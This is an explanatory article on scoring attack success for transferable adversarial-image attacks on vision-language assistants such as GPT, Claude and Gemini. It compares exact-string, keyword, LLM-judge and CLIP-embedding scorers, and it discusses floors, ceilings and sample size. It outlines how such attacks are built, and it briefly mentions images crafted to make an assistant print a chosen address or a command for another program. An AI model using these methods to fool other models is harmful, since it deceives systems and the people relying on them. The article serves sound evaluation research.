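# Scoring attack success against vision-language models that produce free-form text

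## What has to be scored when the model answers in sentences

Vision-language models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and many openly available models, take an image and a text prompt and return text. An adversarial image has pixel values altered so slightly that people notice no change, but the model describes something else. People make such images to deceive automated systems or to protect pictures from them. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists harder CAPTCHAs, facial privacy and keeping images out of AI training among the uses. Papers on these attacks usually summarize their results with one number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of altered images on which the attack worked. When the model answers in sentences, researchers must first decide which answers count as a success.

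### The altered image and the two models

The alteration, or perturbation, has a budget, which usually means that no pixel value may change by more than 16/255 of its full range. Image files commonly store each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so a value of 100 may become anything from 84 to 116. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, adopt this limit as common practice, and most work on vision-language models has kept it. Success can depend heavily on the budget. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported that their method, M-Attack, succeeded against GPT-4o on 95% of images at a budget of 16/255, 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255, using the same scoring method throughout.

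Attackers rarely have access to the inner workings of a commercial model. They therefore compute the alteration on surrogate models, which are openly available, and then show the finished image to the victim model, whose internals they do not know. This is a transfer attack. An attack is targeted if it aims to make the victim describe one chosen target image, and untargeted if it aims only to make the victim's answer wrong. Shahgir and colleagues write the usual targeted objective as

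$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}\big(E_i(x_s+\delta),\, E_i(x_t)\big)$$

Here $x_s$ is the source image, $x_t$ the target image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\epsilon$ the budget. Each $E_i$ is a surrogate encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector. The attacker adjusts the source image's pixels, typically over about 300 small steps, until the surrogates produce similar vectors for it and the target.

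This objective contains no text, and a high value does not guarantee success. Li and colleagues compared several ways of matching the two images, and the one that reached the highest overall similarity had the lowest success rate on the victim models. Success therefore has to be judged from the victim's answer. In November 2026, Shahgir and colleagues tested their strongest attack on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon and reported success rates of 36.8%, 72.1% and 50.7%. Computing each rate required grading a thousand written answers.

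### Why the classifier's formula breaks down

Grading is easy when the victim is an image classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. For a targeted attack on $N$ images,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}) = y_i^{\mathrm{tar}}\big]$$

where $f(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}})$ is the label the victim gives to the $i$-th altered image, $y_i^{\mathrm{tar}}$ is the label the attacker chose, and the bracket counts as 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it does not. Wang and colleagues print the untargeted version, in which the label must differ from the true one. Their test set of 1,000 images comes with a true label and a target label for each image, so anyone who has the victim's outputs will arrive at the same rate.

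*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) calls the targeted formula the "matching rate". It is a strict test. Other networks returned the target label for at most 4% of the altered images computed on a single network, and images with random noise scored 0% on all five networks.

The last experiment in the same paper raised a scoring problem that also arises with sentences. Liu and colleagues sent altered images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service with its own vocabulary of labels. For an image aimed at "stupa", a Buddhist monument, the service returned Buddha, gold, temple, celebration and artistic. For one aimed at "sea lion", it returned sea seal, ocean, head, sea and cute. None of these words equals the target label, so both images score zero under the formula, though the attack plainly had an effect. Liu and colleagues instead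 judged the labels by eye, which they call "a subjective measure", and found that 18% of the images they had computed on several networks together received labels close to the target.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues first define the attacker's goal as they would for a classifier, requiring the victim's text to equal a target description, and then call this intractable to enforce exactly. It would also be useless as a scoring rule, because a scene has countless correct descriptions and the victim will almost never produce the one the experimenter chose. Answers can also be partly right, with the correct person in the wrong activity. A victim may also refuse or hedge, and a classifier has no label for a hedged answer. Among the answers to failed attacks by three earlier methods, Li and colleagues found that between 6% and 76% were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", depending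 on the attack and the victim. They also cite an earlier attack on Google's Bard that succeeded on 22% of images and met with refusals on 5%.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) does not require the answer to equal the target. It counts an attack as successful if the answer semantically agrees with the target, meaning that it describes the target's content and not the source's. This definition is reasonable, but a computer cannot test agreement in meaning as directly as it can test whether two labels are equal. Researchers therefore have to use a substitute test, and they have picked different ones.

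### From the answer to a success rate

Whatever the procedure, the path from an altered image to a published percentage has the same six steps.

1. The experimenter sends the altered image to the victim with a prompt. "Describe this image." is common; Shahgir and colleagues ask for short captions. A long answer has more room for a word that happens to match the target, and also for details that contradict it.
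2. The victim returns its answer. A commercial victim may return a different one on the next call.
3. The experimenter fetches the reference, the thing to compare the answer with.
4. A scorer compares the two and returns a number or a verdict. It may look for matching words, measure the angle between the vectors that an encoder assigns to the two texts, ask a language model, or ask people.
5. If the scorer returns a number, a cut-off turns it into success or failure. Li and colleagues required a similarity rating above 0.3 from a language-model judge. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, required more than 0.5.
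6. The experimenter divides the number of successes by the number of images.

In symbols, with $p$ for the prompt, $r_i$ for the reference, $S$ for the scorer and $\tau$ for the cut-off:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[S\big(f(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}, p),\, r_i\big) \ge \tau\big]$$

The classifier's formula is the special case in which $S$ is 1 for identical labels and 0 otherwise. In all other cases the experimenter chooses $p$, $r$, $S$ and $\tau$, so two papers can report "ASR" for the same attack on the same victim and mean different things. For example, M-Attack scored 95% on GPT-4o in its original paper but 60.3% in Jia and colleagues' evaluation, which used a higher cut-off and ten times as many images.

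The success rate computed in the last step depends on which queries $N$ counts. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), a study of attacks on image-text matching, scores only queries that return a non-empty answer. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 images and the victim returns nothing for 20 others. The rate is 40% over all images and 50% over the answered ones. The size of $N$ also affects how precise the rate is. Li and colleagues took their main results from 100 images, as did Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, whereas Jia and colleagues used 1,000. For an attack that truly works half the time, sampling error alone can move the result by about ten percentage points either way with 100 images, and by about three with 1,000. A five-point gap between two attacks on 100 images may therefore be due to sampling error.

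### What the answer is compared with

One kind of reference is a target sentence. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) pairs each source image with a caption drawn at random from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Scoring every victim against the same reference makes comparison between victims cleaner, but it assumes that this one sentence captures what matters. If the annotator wrote about the cake in a picture and the victim writes about the child, both may be right and still have little in common.

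Another option is to score the answer against a list of keywords. Li and colleagues labelled each target image by hand with several words and counted how many the answer matched, which gives the keyword rates. This assumes that the annotator picked the right words and that the words matter equally. It also ignores the relations between them. For example, "a kid watches a dog eating a cake" matches all of "kid, eating, cake", even though the dog is the one eating. Hand-labelling is also slow, so for a larger test on 1,000 images, Li and colleagues instead reported judge-based rates at several cut-offs.

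The most convenient reference is the victim's own caption of the target image. The experimenter asks the victim to caption the unaltered target and compares that caption with the victim's answer to the attacked image, usually using GPTScore, in which a language model rates their similarity from 0 to 1. Li et al., Jia et al., Shahgir et al., and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy all do this. The method needs no human labour, and both texts come in the same style. But if the victim misreads the clean target, an answer that describes the scene correctly can score badly. The reference captions also differ between victims, so success rates for GPT and Claude measure closeness to different texts.

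Untargeted attacks have no target to compare the answer with, so the clean source image can serve as the reference. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), a judge model receives that image and the victim model's answer and decides whether they match.

### Four answers to one image

An invented example will help to compare the scorers. The source image shows a bird on a branch. The target image carries the keywords "kid, eating, cake", which Li and colleagues use to illustrate their labelling. An attacker has altered the bird picture so that the surrogates assign it a vector close to that of the cake picture, and has sent it to a victim with the prompt "Describe this image." Suppose the victim gives one of these answers:

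- (A) A child eating birthday cake.
- (B) A young person at a table with food.
- (C) A blurry abstract pattern.
- (D) A bird on a branch.

Answer A describes the target scene, though it uses "child" where the list has "kid". Answer B is a fair description of the target, but it is general enough to fit many other photographs. Answer C no longer mentions the bird, but it doesn't mention a cake either. Answer D is what the victim model might well have written about the unaltered photograph.

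### What a good scorer has to do

A scorer should agree with careful people, since "the attack worked" means that someone who reads the answer would recognise the target in it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked their judge against human verdicts on 300 answers and found 93.7% agreement. Such a figure depends on the mix of answers, because almost any scorer will agree with people on a set full of As and Ds, while disagreements are likely to be over the Bs.

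The scoring method should also report a low success rate when the attack has no real effect. Random noise scored 0% with Liu and colleagues because it is unlikely to produce one exact label out of a thousand by accident. Sentences can match by accident more easily. If the source shows a man at a desk and the target a woman at a kitchen table, an accurate description of the untouched source may already overlap with the reference. Evaluators can easily measure this overlap by running the unaltered source images through the same six steps, against the same references, and reporting the result beside the attack's. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses a related safeguard for classifiers. It counts only fakes that the detector caught before the attack, so that the attack gets no credit for the detector's earlier mistakes.

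A scorer should also preserve the ranking of attacks. Most papers in this field argue that a new attack beats an old one, and a scorer that is uniformly too harsh or too lenient does limited damage to that argument as long as the order stays the same. But the order can change with the scorer. On GPT-5, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's best attack is nearly tied with M-Attack under the language-model judge, at 97% to 96%. When an answer must instead match at least two of the three keywords, their attack trails 39% to 63%.

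Finally, the number should be repeatable, though the scorer can't fully control this. *On Success and Simplicity* switches off random sampling for the models it runs locally, but notes that the commercial interfaces don't expose a seed, the setting that would let an experimenter replay the same random choices. When the victim's caption is the reference, both the answer and the text it has to match can vary between runs. A language-model judge can add more randomness. Experimenters can save the answers and references and publish them with the judge's prompt, as Li and Jia and their colleagues do. Others can then at least rescore the same texts, even if the victim would no longer produce them.

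## Matching words: exact strings and keyword rates

The simplest scorer is a string comparison, which takes a few lines of code. It suits attacks on older image-captioning networks, where the attacker has full access to the model. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hongge Chen and colleagues gave such attacks two kinds of goal. The network had to produce either an exact caption or a caption that contained every keyword on a short list, in any position. A program can check either goal from the output, and anyone who runs the check will get the same count.

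Goals like these depend on access to the victim's word probabilities. A captioning network writes one word at a time, assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each step. An attacker who can compute how each pixel affects those probabilities can alter the image to make the wanted word more likely at each step, until the network writes the wanted sentence. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no such access, and the surrogates are usually encoders that don't generate text. Li and colleagues therefore replace the target description with an image that fits it. Their attack no longer aims for specific wording, so a scorer that required it would test for something the attacker isn't trying to achieve.

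Exact matching still makes sense when the attacker wants a fixed string, such as when an altered image is meant to make an assistant print a certain web address or a command that another program will run. A paraphrased web address would be useless to the attacker. The test's floor, the success rate it reports when the attack has no real effect, is practically zero because no model prints a particular forty-character string by accident. An evaluator would still check whether the answer contains the string rather than equals it, since an assistant may put the address inside a sentence.

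### Counting keywords

When the goal is a description, evaluators fall back on the looser of the two 2018 goals and look for keywords. Earlier attack papers had looked for words that named the "semantic main object" of the target image. Li and colleagues objected that nobody had defined the main object or said what counted as naming it, which let the evaluator's own leanings into the result and made it hard to reproduce. Their keyword matching rate (KMR) was meant to fix this. The scorer computes the share of an image's hand-labelled keywords that the victim's answer matches. If image $i$ has $K_i$ keywords and the answer matches $m_i$ of them, then

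$$\mathrm{KMR}_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{m_i}{K_i} \ge \tau\right]$$

This is the general formula for a success rate, with the matched share as the scorer. Li and colleagues use cut-offs of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which they describe as at least one keyword matched, over half matched, and all matched. With three keywords, as in "kid, eating, cake", the matched share can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so the cut-offs require one, two and three matches. This is why later papers write KMR@1, KMR@2 and KMR@3.

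That translation works only for three keywords, a number Li and colleagues give as an example but don't require. With five keywords, a single match is a share of 0.2, which fails the lowest cut-off, so the "at least one" level requires two matches. With four, two matches reach exactly 0.5, which passes the formula above though it isn't over half. An image with one keyword passes all three levels or none. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy avoid the problem by assigning exactly three keywords to every target.

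The keyword matching rate (KMR) depends heavily on the cut-off. On GPT-4o, the same 100 answers to M-Attack's images score 82% at the lowest cut-off, 54% at the middle one and 13% at the highest. Li and colleagues read the 13% as evidence that few attacks carry over the whole scene. That may be right, but a victim model won't always mention every keyword even when it is shown the clean target image. If it mentioned each of three keywords 80% of the time, independently, it would mention all three only 51% of the time, and that would be the ceiling for a perfect attack. An evaluator can measure the ceiling by running the unaltered target images through the same scorer. The main result tables in this literature list only attacks, so a reader can't tell how far a KMR@3 of 13% is below its ceiling.

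### Who decides that a word matches

A scorer that looks for the literal keywords finds no match for "kid" in answer A from the earlier example ("A child eating birthday cake."). The scorer has to allow for synonyms, and Li and colleagues leave this to GPT-4o. Their prompt contains the answer and the keyword list. For each keyword, the model first looks for the exact word and, if it finds none, looks for words or phrases of similar meaning. For example, the prompt says that "bite" could match "chew" and "snow-covered" could match "snow". The model must then return each matched keyword with the words that matched it, copied exactly from the answer.

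The copied words are useful because anyone can check them. If GPT-4o matches "cake" to "birthday cake", a short program can confirm that the phrase occurs in the answer, and a person can quickly judge whether the match is fair. Li and colleagues, who accurately call the procedure "semi-automated", checked 20% of the outputs by hand for consistency. They don't report an agreement rate, so we don't know how often the matcher was wrong.

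Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also use GPT-4o, with a shorter and looser prompt. They ask it whether the description mentions or implies any of the three keywords, and it returns only a list of the matched keywords. Implying a keyword is a weaker condition than having a similar meaning, since a description of a birthday party implies a cake even if it has no word for cake. The reply also doesn't quote the description, so a reader who wants to dispute a match has to reread the description and guess which part led to the match.

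The table scores the four invented answers by hand under three rules. A careful reader would probably give the same counts, but GPT-4o might well differ on answer B.

| Answer | Same word only | Similar meaning | Mentioned or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: A child eating birthday cake. | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B: A young person at a table with food. | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3, or 2 if "food" passes for "cake" | 2 of 3, or 3 if "food" passes for "cake" |
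| C: A blurry abstract pattern. | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| D: A bird on a branch. | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| KMR@1 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| KMR@2 | 25% | 25% or 50% | 50% |
| KMR@3 | 0% | 25% | 25% or 50% |

Only the scores for A and B change with the matching rule. Answer A is clearly a success, but it misses full marks under the literal rule because of one synonym. Answer B goes from no matches to two or three as the rule loosens, though its wording stays the same. C and D score the same because a keyword count measures only what an answer shares with the target, not whether the bird has disappeared.

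So two papers that both report KMR@2 may have applied different tests, and the difference will be largest for attacks that produce many vague half-successes like B.

### Whether the count is free of judgement

Some researchers present KMR as a check on language-model judges. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called FRA-Attack. The paper's two main measures both depend on a GPT-4o judge, so it adds KMR as a "judgment-free cross-check".

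The paper's own appendix on prompts makes the description hard to accept. No person labels the target images. Instead, GPT-4o reads a caption of the target and extracts up to three concrete nouns that identify the main subjects. The scorer then checks whether the victim's answer to the attacked image contains those nouns or their synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words by synonym. This lookup involves almost no judgement, since it should return the same result every time for the same nouns and there is no 0-to-1 rating to threshold at 0.5. But the nouns depend on GPT-4o's opinion about what matters in the scene, and GPT-4o also does the judging.

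The caption is the other weak point. The keyword-extraction template and the judge template use the same target caption, which the victim itself writes in this set-up. If the victim misreads the clean target, it corrupts both the keywords and the judge's reference. A cross-check is most useful when its errors have different causes from those of the method it checks, but here keyword matching and the judge share both the model and the input.

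Restricting the list to nouns leaves out actions, so for the cake picture GPT-4o might return "kid, cake" without the eating. WordNet lists "child" and "kid" as synonyms, so answer A would match both nouns. Answer B would match neither, because synonym sets leave out more general words, such as "food" for "cake". The lookup is therefore stricter on vague answers than either of the GPT-4o matchers, as a control arguably should be. With only two nouns, a majority means both, so the middle and top levels become the same test.

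Yuan and colleagues also draw a conclusion from the three levels that their figures don't support. They report that FRA-Attack's lead over the next best method, a later version of M-Attack, widens as the matching gets stricter and is largest when the answer must contain every keyword. The lead is largest at the strictest level on GPT-5.4, where FRA-Attack is ahead by 1 point for any keyword, behind by 2 for a majority and ahead by 9 for all. But on Gemini-3-flash its lead falls from 9 points for a majority to 1 for all, and on Llama-3.2 it falls from 11 to 2. The rates on the commercial models are all whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 images but would always happen with 100, so each point is probably one image. Small samples would be expected to produce uneven leads like these.

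Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, also use KMR to complement a language-model judge. Their target sentences are captions that an open model wrote for MS-COCO photographs, and their keywords describe the target sentence. They don't say who chose the keywords or how they matched them to the answers. The name KMR therefore covers four different procedures.

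| Paper | Where the keywords come from | How the scorer matches them |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | People label the target image | GPT-4o accepts the same word or a similar meaning and copies out the matching words |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Three keywords assigned in advance | GPT-4o accepts a keyword that the answer mentions or implies |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-4o extracts up to three nouns from a caption of the target | Lookup of the noun or its WordNet synonyms |
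| Kwak and colleagues | A set fixed in advance to describe the target sentence | Not stated |

### How keyword counts go wrong

An answer can contain a keyword while denying that the object is there. A WordNet lookup will count "cake" in "There is no cake in this picture." GPT-4o might recognize the negation, but Li and colleagues' procedure begins with a search for the exact word and doesn't mention negation, so a model that follows it exactly will also count the match. An answer that says a bird's white crest looks like icing on a cake will match "cake" too, though it describes a bird. Answers that hedge, for instance by listing several things a blurred shape might be, can match keywords that they offer only as possibilities.

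Generic keywords do more damage because ordinary answers contain them. Most photographs of daily life contain a person, a table, a tree or a street. One such keyword is enough to turn an accidental overlap between source and target into a match, even if the annotator who picks "man" has described the target correctly. Yuan and colleagues reduce the problem somewhat by asking for nouns that identify the main subjects, but the main subject of many photographs is a man or a woman. A better list would favour words that distinguish the target from the source, which an evaluator can only write after seeing both images. None of the four papers describes making such a list.

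Longer answers can produce many more accidental matches. Suppose each sentence of an unrelated description has a 3% chance of containing something that the matcher accepts for a given keyword. With three keywords and a one-sentence answer, the chance of at least one accidental match is $1 - 0.97^3$, or about 9%. With five sentences it is $1 - 0.97^{15}$, or about 37%. The real chances won't be independent or equal, but longer answers should still match by accident more often. A prompt like "Describe this image." sets no length limit, and commercial assistants differ in how much they write, so some of the difference in KMR@1 between two victims may come from answer length. Kwak and colleagues cap the answer at 25 words in the examples they print, which would limit the effect.

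Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested whether the wording of the prompt matters. They gave the victim models the same altered images with four prompts, including one that asked for detail and one that asked for a concise description, and success rates changed by at most three points. But they scored that test with the GPT-4o similarity judge, which is typically instructed to ignore extra detail. A keyword count has no such instruction, so the result doesn't show that keyword rates are equally stable across prompts.

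The last difficulty with KMR is the labour of labelling keywords by hand, which kept Li and colleagues from using it on 1,000 images. They reported judge-based rates instead, so the measure that was meant to be less biased was missing where the sample was large enough to give precise rates. The labelling is less work than it seems, since one set of labels would serve every attack on the same target images if the labellers published it. Having GPT-4o extract the keywords removes the labour but reintroduces the model judgement that KMR was meant to avoid.

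### Estimating the keyword floor

Li and colleagues' tables have no row for unaltered source images, which would give the keyword floor directly, but their results for an attack that barely works allow an estimate.

That attack is AttackVLM, an early transfer method that usually relies on a single surrogate. Li and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and its KMR@1 was 8% at all three. An attack with a real effect should improve when the budget quadruples, and M-Attack's KMR@1 rose from 30% to 74% to 82% over the same range. AttackVLM's judge-based success rate on the same images was 2%, 1% and 2%. These results suggest, though Li and colleagues do not say so, that most of the 8% are accidental matches and that the floor for KMR@1 in their set-up is close to 8%.

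This is only an inference, and several things weaken it. Eight images out of 100 is a small count, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. The equal rates at three budgets amount to little more than one measurement if the same image pairs share a keyword each time. When Li and colleagues varied the attack's step size, the rate on GPT-4o ranged from 4% to 8%. AttackVLM may also change the answers without steering them to the target. On Gemini 2.0, 45% of its failed attacks produced vague descriptions, which probably match fewer keywords than a plain description of the source would, so the true floor there could be higher than the 6% to 9% that AttackVLM scored.

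Other weak attacks scored in a similar range. At the smallest budget, AttackVLM and two other older methods, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, scored between 3% and 10% on KMR@1 across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, with an average of 6%. Their average judge-based rate was a little over 2%. But AdvDiffVLM, which uses an image-generating diffusion model, scored only 2%, 1% and 0% on the three victims at the full budget. If accidental matches alone produced 8%, it should have scored about the same. With 100 images the gap could be luck, or the answers to its images may have been less wordy, but it is a reason to treat 8% as the upper end for this set-up and not as a constant.

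Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy provide a second estimate of the floor, using newer victim models: GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran AttackVLM with three different surrogates, and KMR@1 was between 3% and 8%, compared with 0% to 4% for the judge. Their prompt counts keywords that the answer only implies, which should raise the floor, but their floor is no higher than Li and colleagues'. This makes it less likely that the looser prompt has a large effect on unrelated answers, but it doesn't prove the prompt is harmless, because the two papers used different victims and keywords.

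The third estimate is much higher. In Kwak and colleagues' tables, the weakest attack is X-Transfer, with a judge-based success rate of 1% on each of the four victims they also scored with keywords. Its KMR@1 is 23% on Llama 4 Maverick, 18% on Grok 4 Fast, 21% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 24% on GPT-5 mini. Roughly one answer in five therefore shares a keyword with the target, although the answers show no other sign that the attack worked. More generic keywords, looser matching or longer answers could each explain this, but the paper doesn't describe its keywords in enough detail to tell which. X-Transfer also alters the images far more than the other attacks, with an average pixel change about six times M-Attack's, so its answers may not resemble answers to clean images.

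The floor falls quickly at the stricter levels. On KMR@2, AttackVLM scores 2% to 4% on GPT-4o across the three budgets and 1% to 4% on the newer assistants, and X-Transfer scores 8% to 11%. On KMR@3, nearly all of these rates are 0% or 1%. KMR@2 therefore suits someone who wants a keyword rate with little accidental matching, though it will miss some real successes such as answer B.

A reader who has only KMR@1 can correct for the floor roughly. Suppose the attack truly works on a share $s$ of the images, that a true success always matches at least one keyword, and that the remaining answers match by accident at the floor rate $f$. The observed rate is then $r = s + (1-s)f$, and so

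$$s = \frac{r - f}{1 - f}$$

The correction barely changes the scores of strong attacks but can remove a weak attack's whole result. With a floor of 8%, M-Attack's 82% on GPT-4o becomes 80%. On Claude 3.5 at a budget of 4/255, M-Attack scored 5% and AttackVLM 6%, so the keyword rate gives no evidence that M-Attack had any effect there.

Kwak and colleagues' figures for AnyAttack allow a test of the correction. Its KMR@1 on the same four victims is 36%, 40%, 29% and 31%, an average of about a third. Using X-Transfer's rate on each victim as the floor lowers these to 17%, 27%, 10% and 9%, an average of 16%. The judge, at its most lenient cut-off of 0.3, counted 14%, 14%, 10% and 14% as successes, an average of 13%. KMR@1 is more than twice the judge's rate before the correction and close to it on average afterwards, which is some support for reading X-Transfer's rates as accidental matches.

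## Comparing embeddings of the answer and the target

To score answers by counting keywords, someone has to choose the words and decide whether "child" counts as "kid". Comparing embeddings requires neither decision. A program turns the victim model's answer and a target sentence into lists of numbers, then measures how closely the two lists agree. The score is graded, so an answer like B in the earlier example ("A young person at a table with food.") can fall between a clear success and a clear failure.

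### From a sentence to a number

A network called a text encoder does the conversion. It splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. Several layers then adjust each token's vector based on other tokens in the sentence. Finally, the encoder returns one fixed-length vector for the whole sentence, called its embedding.

Most papers on these attacks have used the text encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. OpenAI trained this encoder together with an image encoder so that an image and its own caption would get similar vectors and mismatched pairs would not. The training never compared one text with another, so two captions get similar vectors only because they fit similar images.

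The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose an encoder gives the target sentence the vector (2, 1, 2) and answer A the vector (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. If answer D, the bird, gets (2, −2, 1), the sum is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 and the cosine is 0.44. Real encoders produce vectors with several hundred entries, but 0.44 is a realistic score for two unrelated captions. Many papers multiply the cosine by 100.

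### The CLIP score in AttackVLM

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttackVLM, the method whose weak results served above to estimate the keyword floor. A text-to-image model generates a target image from each target sentence, and a CLIP encoder serves as the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the victim's answer and the target sentence under five CLIP text encoders, named after their paired image encoders (RN-50, RN-101, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14), and averaged the five values. They set no cut-off, so the result is a mean score rather than a success rate.

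Across six openly available victim models, the average score for unaltered images ranged from 0.39 to 0.46. On LLaVA, one of the six, the best attack that did not query the victim raised the average from 0.388 to 0.400. The same attack raised the average much more on Unidiffuser, which itself uses a CLIP image encoder, from 0.402 to 0.700 (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024, *Chain of Attack*).

A rise of 0.012 is hard to interpret. Suppose a share $s$ of the answers moves to the target and scores $h$ on average, while the rest stay at the clean score $c$. The mean then rises by $s(h-c)$. If $h$ is about 0.85, which is typical of close paraphrases, the rise on LLaVA corresponds to fewer than 3% of the images. But the mean would rise by the same amount if every answer's score rose by 0.012 and none described the target. Xie and colleagues make this objection with a hypothetical example in which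 the score rises from 40% to 45%. Readers cannot tell whether a person would judge the answer closer to the target or whether it has only moved away from the original description.

Later papers scored attacks in different ways. Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvDiffVLM in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*. They kept the score with a single encoder and added a success rate that requires the answer to include the target's main object. Li and colleagues later criticized this criterion as undefined. Xie and colleagues kept all five encoders and added a language model's verdict. For captioning, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, replaced the CLIP score with older metrics that count shared words. Recent papers on commercial assistants mostly report a language-model judge's ratings, and their AvgSim is the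 mean of those ratings, not a cosine.

Papers also use the name "CLIP score" for measures that run in opposite directions. *MAA* (2025) compares the model's answer to the altered image with its answer to the clean one, and *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) compares an image with a caption.

| Work | What the score compares | Effect of a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Answer and target sentence, five text encoders | Score rises |
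| Guo and colleagues | Answer and target sentence, one text encoder | Score rises |
| Xie and colleagues | Answer and target sentence, five text encoders | Score rises |
| *MAA* | Answer to the altered image and answer to the clean image | Score falls |
| *Break the Visual Perception* | Image and caption | Score falls |

### A scale with no zero

A reader might expect unrelated sentences to score around 0. In Guo and colleagues' tests, unattacked images scored between 0.477 and 0.529 on five victims, and their success rate was 0% on all of them. The likely cause is the geometry of the embeddings. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, cite work showing that CLIP's vectors lie on a thin shell whose centre is some way from the origin. All the vectors therefore share a part that points towards that centre. Write two embeddings as $u = m + e$ and $v = m + e'$,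 where $m$ is the shared part and $e$ and $e'$ are equally long and perpendicular to $m$ and to each other. Then

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \|e\|^2}$$

A floor of 0.45 would mean that the shared part accounts for 45% of each vector's squared length. An evaluator could bring the floor near zero by subtracting $m$ from every embedding before comparing them, but the floors in these papers show that their evaluators didn't do this.

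The scale has no obvious cut-off either. The supplement to *Chain of Attack* gives CLIP scores for several captions against the target "A close up of a vase with flowers":

| Caption | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| A close up of a vase with flowers in it. | 99.6 |
| Flowers in a vase by person. | 80.6 |
| A picture of flowers on a table. | 76.6 |
| A girl with flowers. | 74.6 |
| A bouquet of flowers in a shop window. | 74.2 |
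| Rooster in the garden. | 60.5 |

Many people would accept the flowers on a table as a success and reject the girl, but the girl scores two points higher. The rooster, a plain failure, scores 60.5. For another target, a teddy bear in a bathtub, a caption about a fish in shallow water scored 48.3. A cut-off of 55 would correctly reject the fish caption but count the rooster as a success.

The floor, the score of unattacked images, also depends on the encoder and the test set. On the captioning model ViECap, Xie and colleagues' unattacked images score 47.2 with ViT-B/32 and 35.2 with ViT-L/14. Xie's group and Guo's both tested unattacked images on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with the ViT-B/32 encoder, and got 47.7 and 51.9. The two groups used different source images, and Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 trim the target sentences. The four-point difference between their scores is more than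 ten times what AttackVLM added to the average on the same model in Xie and colleagues' table (44.6 to 44.9).

Raw scores therefore can't be compared across victims. Two of Xie and colleagues' results average 65.6 on Unidiffuser and 65.8 on the captioning model SmallCap, but the average scores from their language-model judge were 80.2% and 47.1%. The judge gives an answer 1 if it matches the target, 0.5 if it matches neither the target nor the original description, and 0 if the attack failed. Subtracting each victim's clean score removes much of the discrepancy, leaving gains of 25.4 and 17.7 points. Guo and colleagues' figures show the same pattern. AdvDiffVLM scored 0.644 on BLIP2 and 0.652 on Img2LLM, with success rates of 66.7% and 43.8%, but the gain over clean images was larger on BLIP2.

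These papers include a row for clean images, which the main keyword tables lack. *MAA* also reports the similarity between the answers to clean images and the same answers in random order. For an untargeted attack, this baseline shows how low the score gets when two answers describe unrelated images.

### Word order, negation and long answers

Keyword counts don't capture who does what to whom, and CLIP embeddings are little better. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,757 sets of three captions. Two captions in each set are paraphrases, and the third keeps most of the words of one of them but changes the meaning. In the text-only test, an encoder gets a set right if the two paraphrases are closer to each other than either is to the third caption. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, since there are three pairs.

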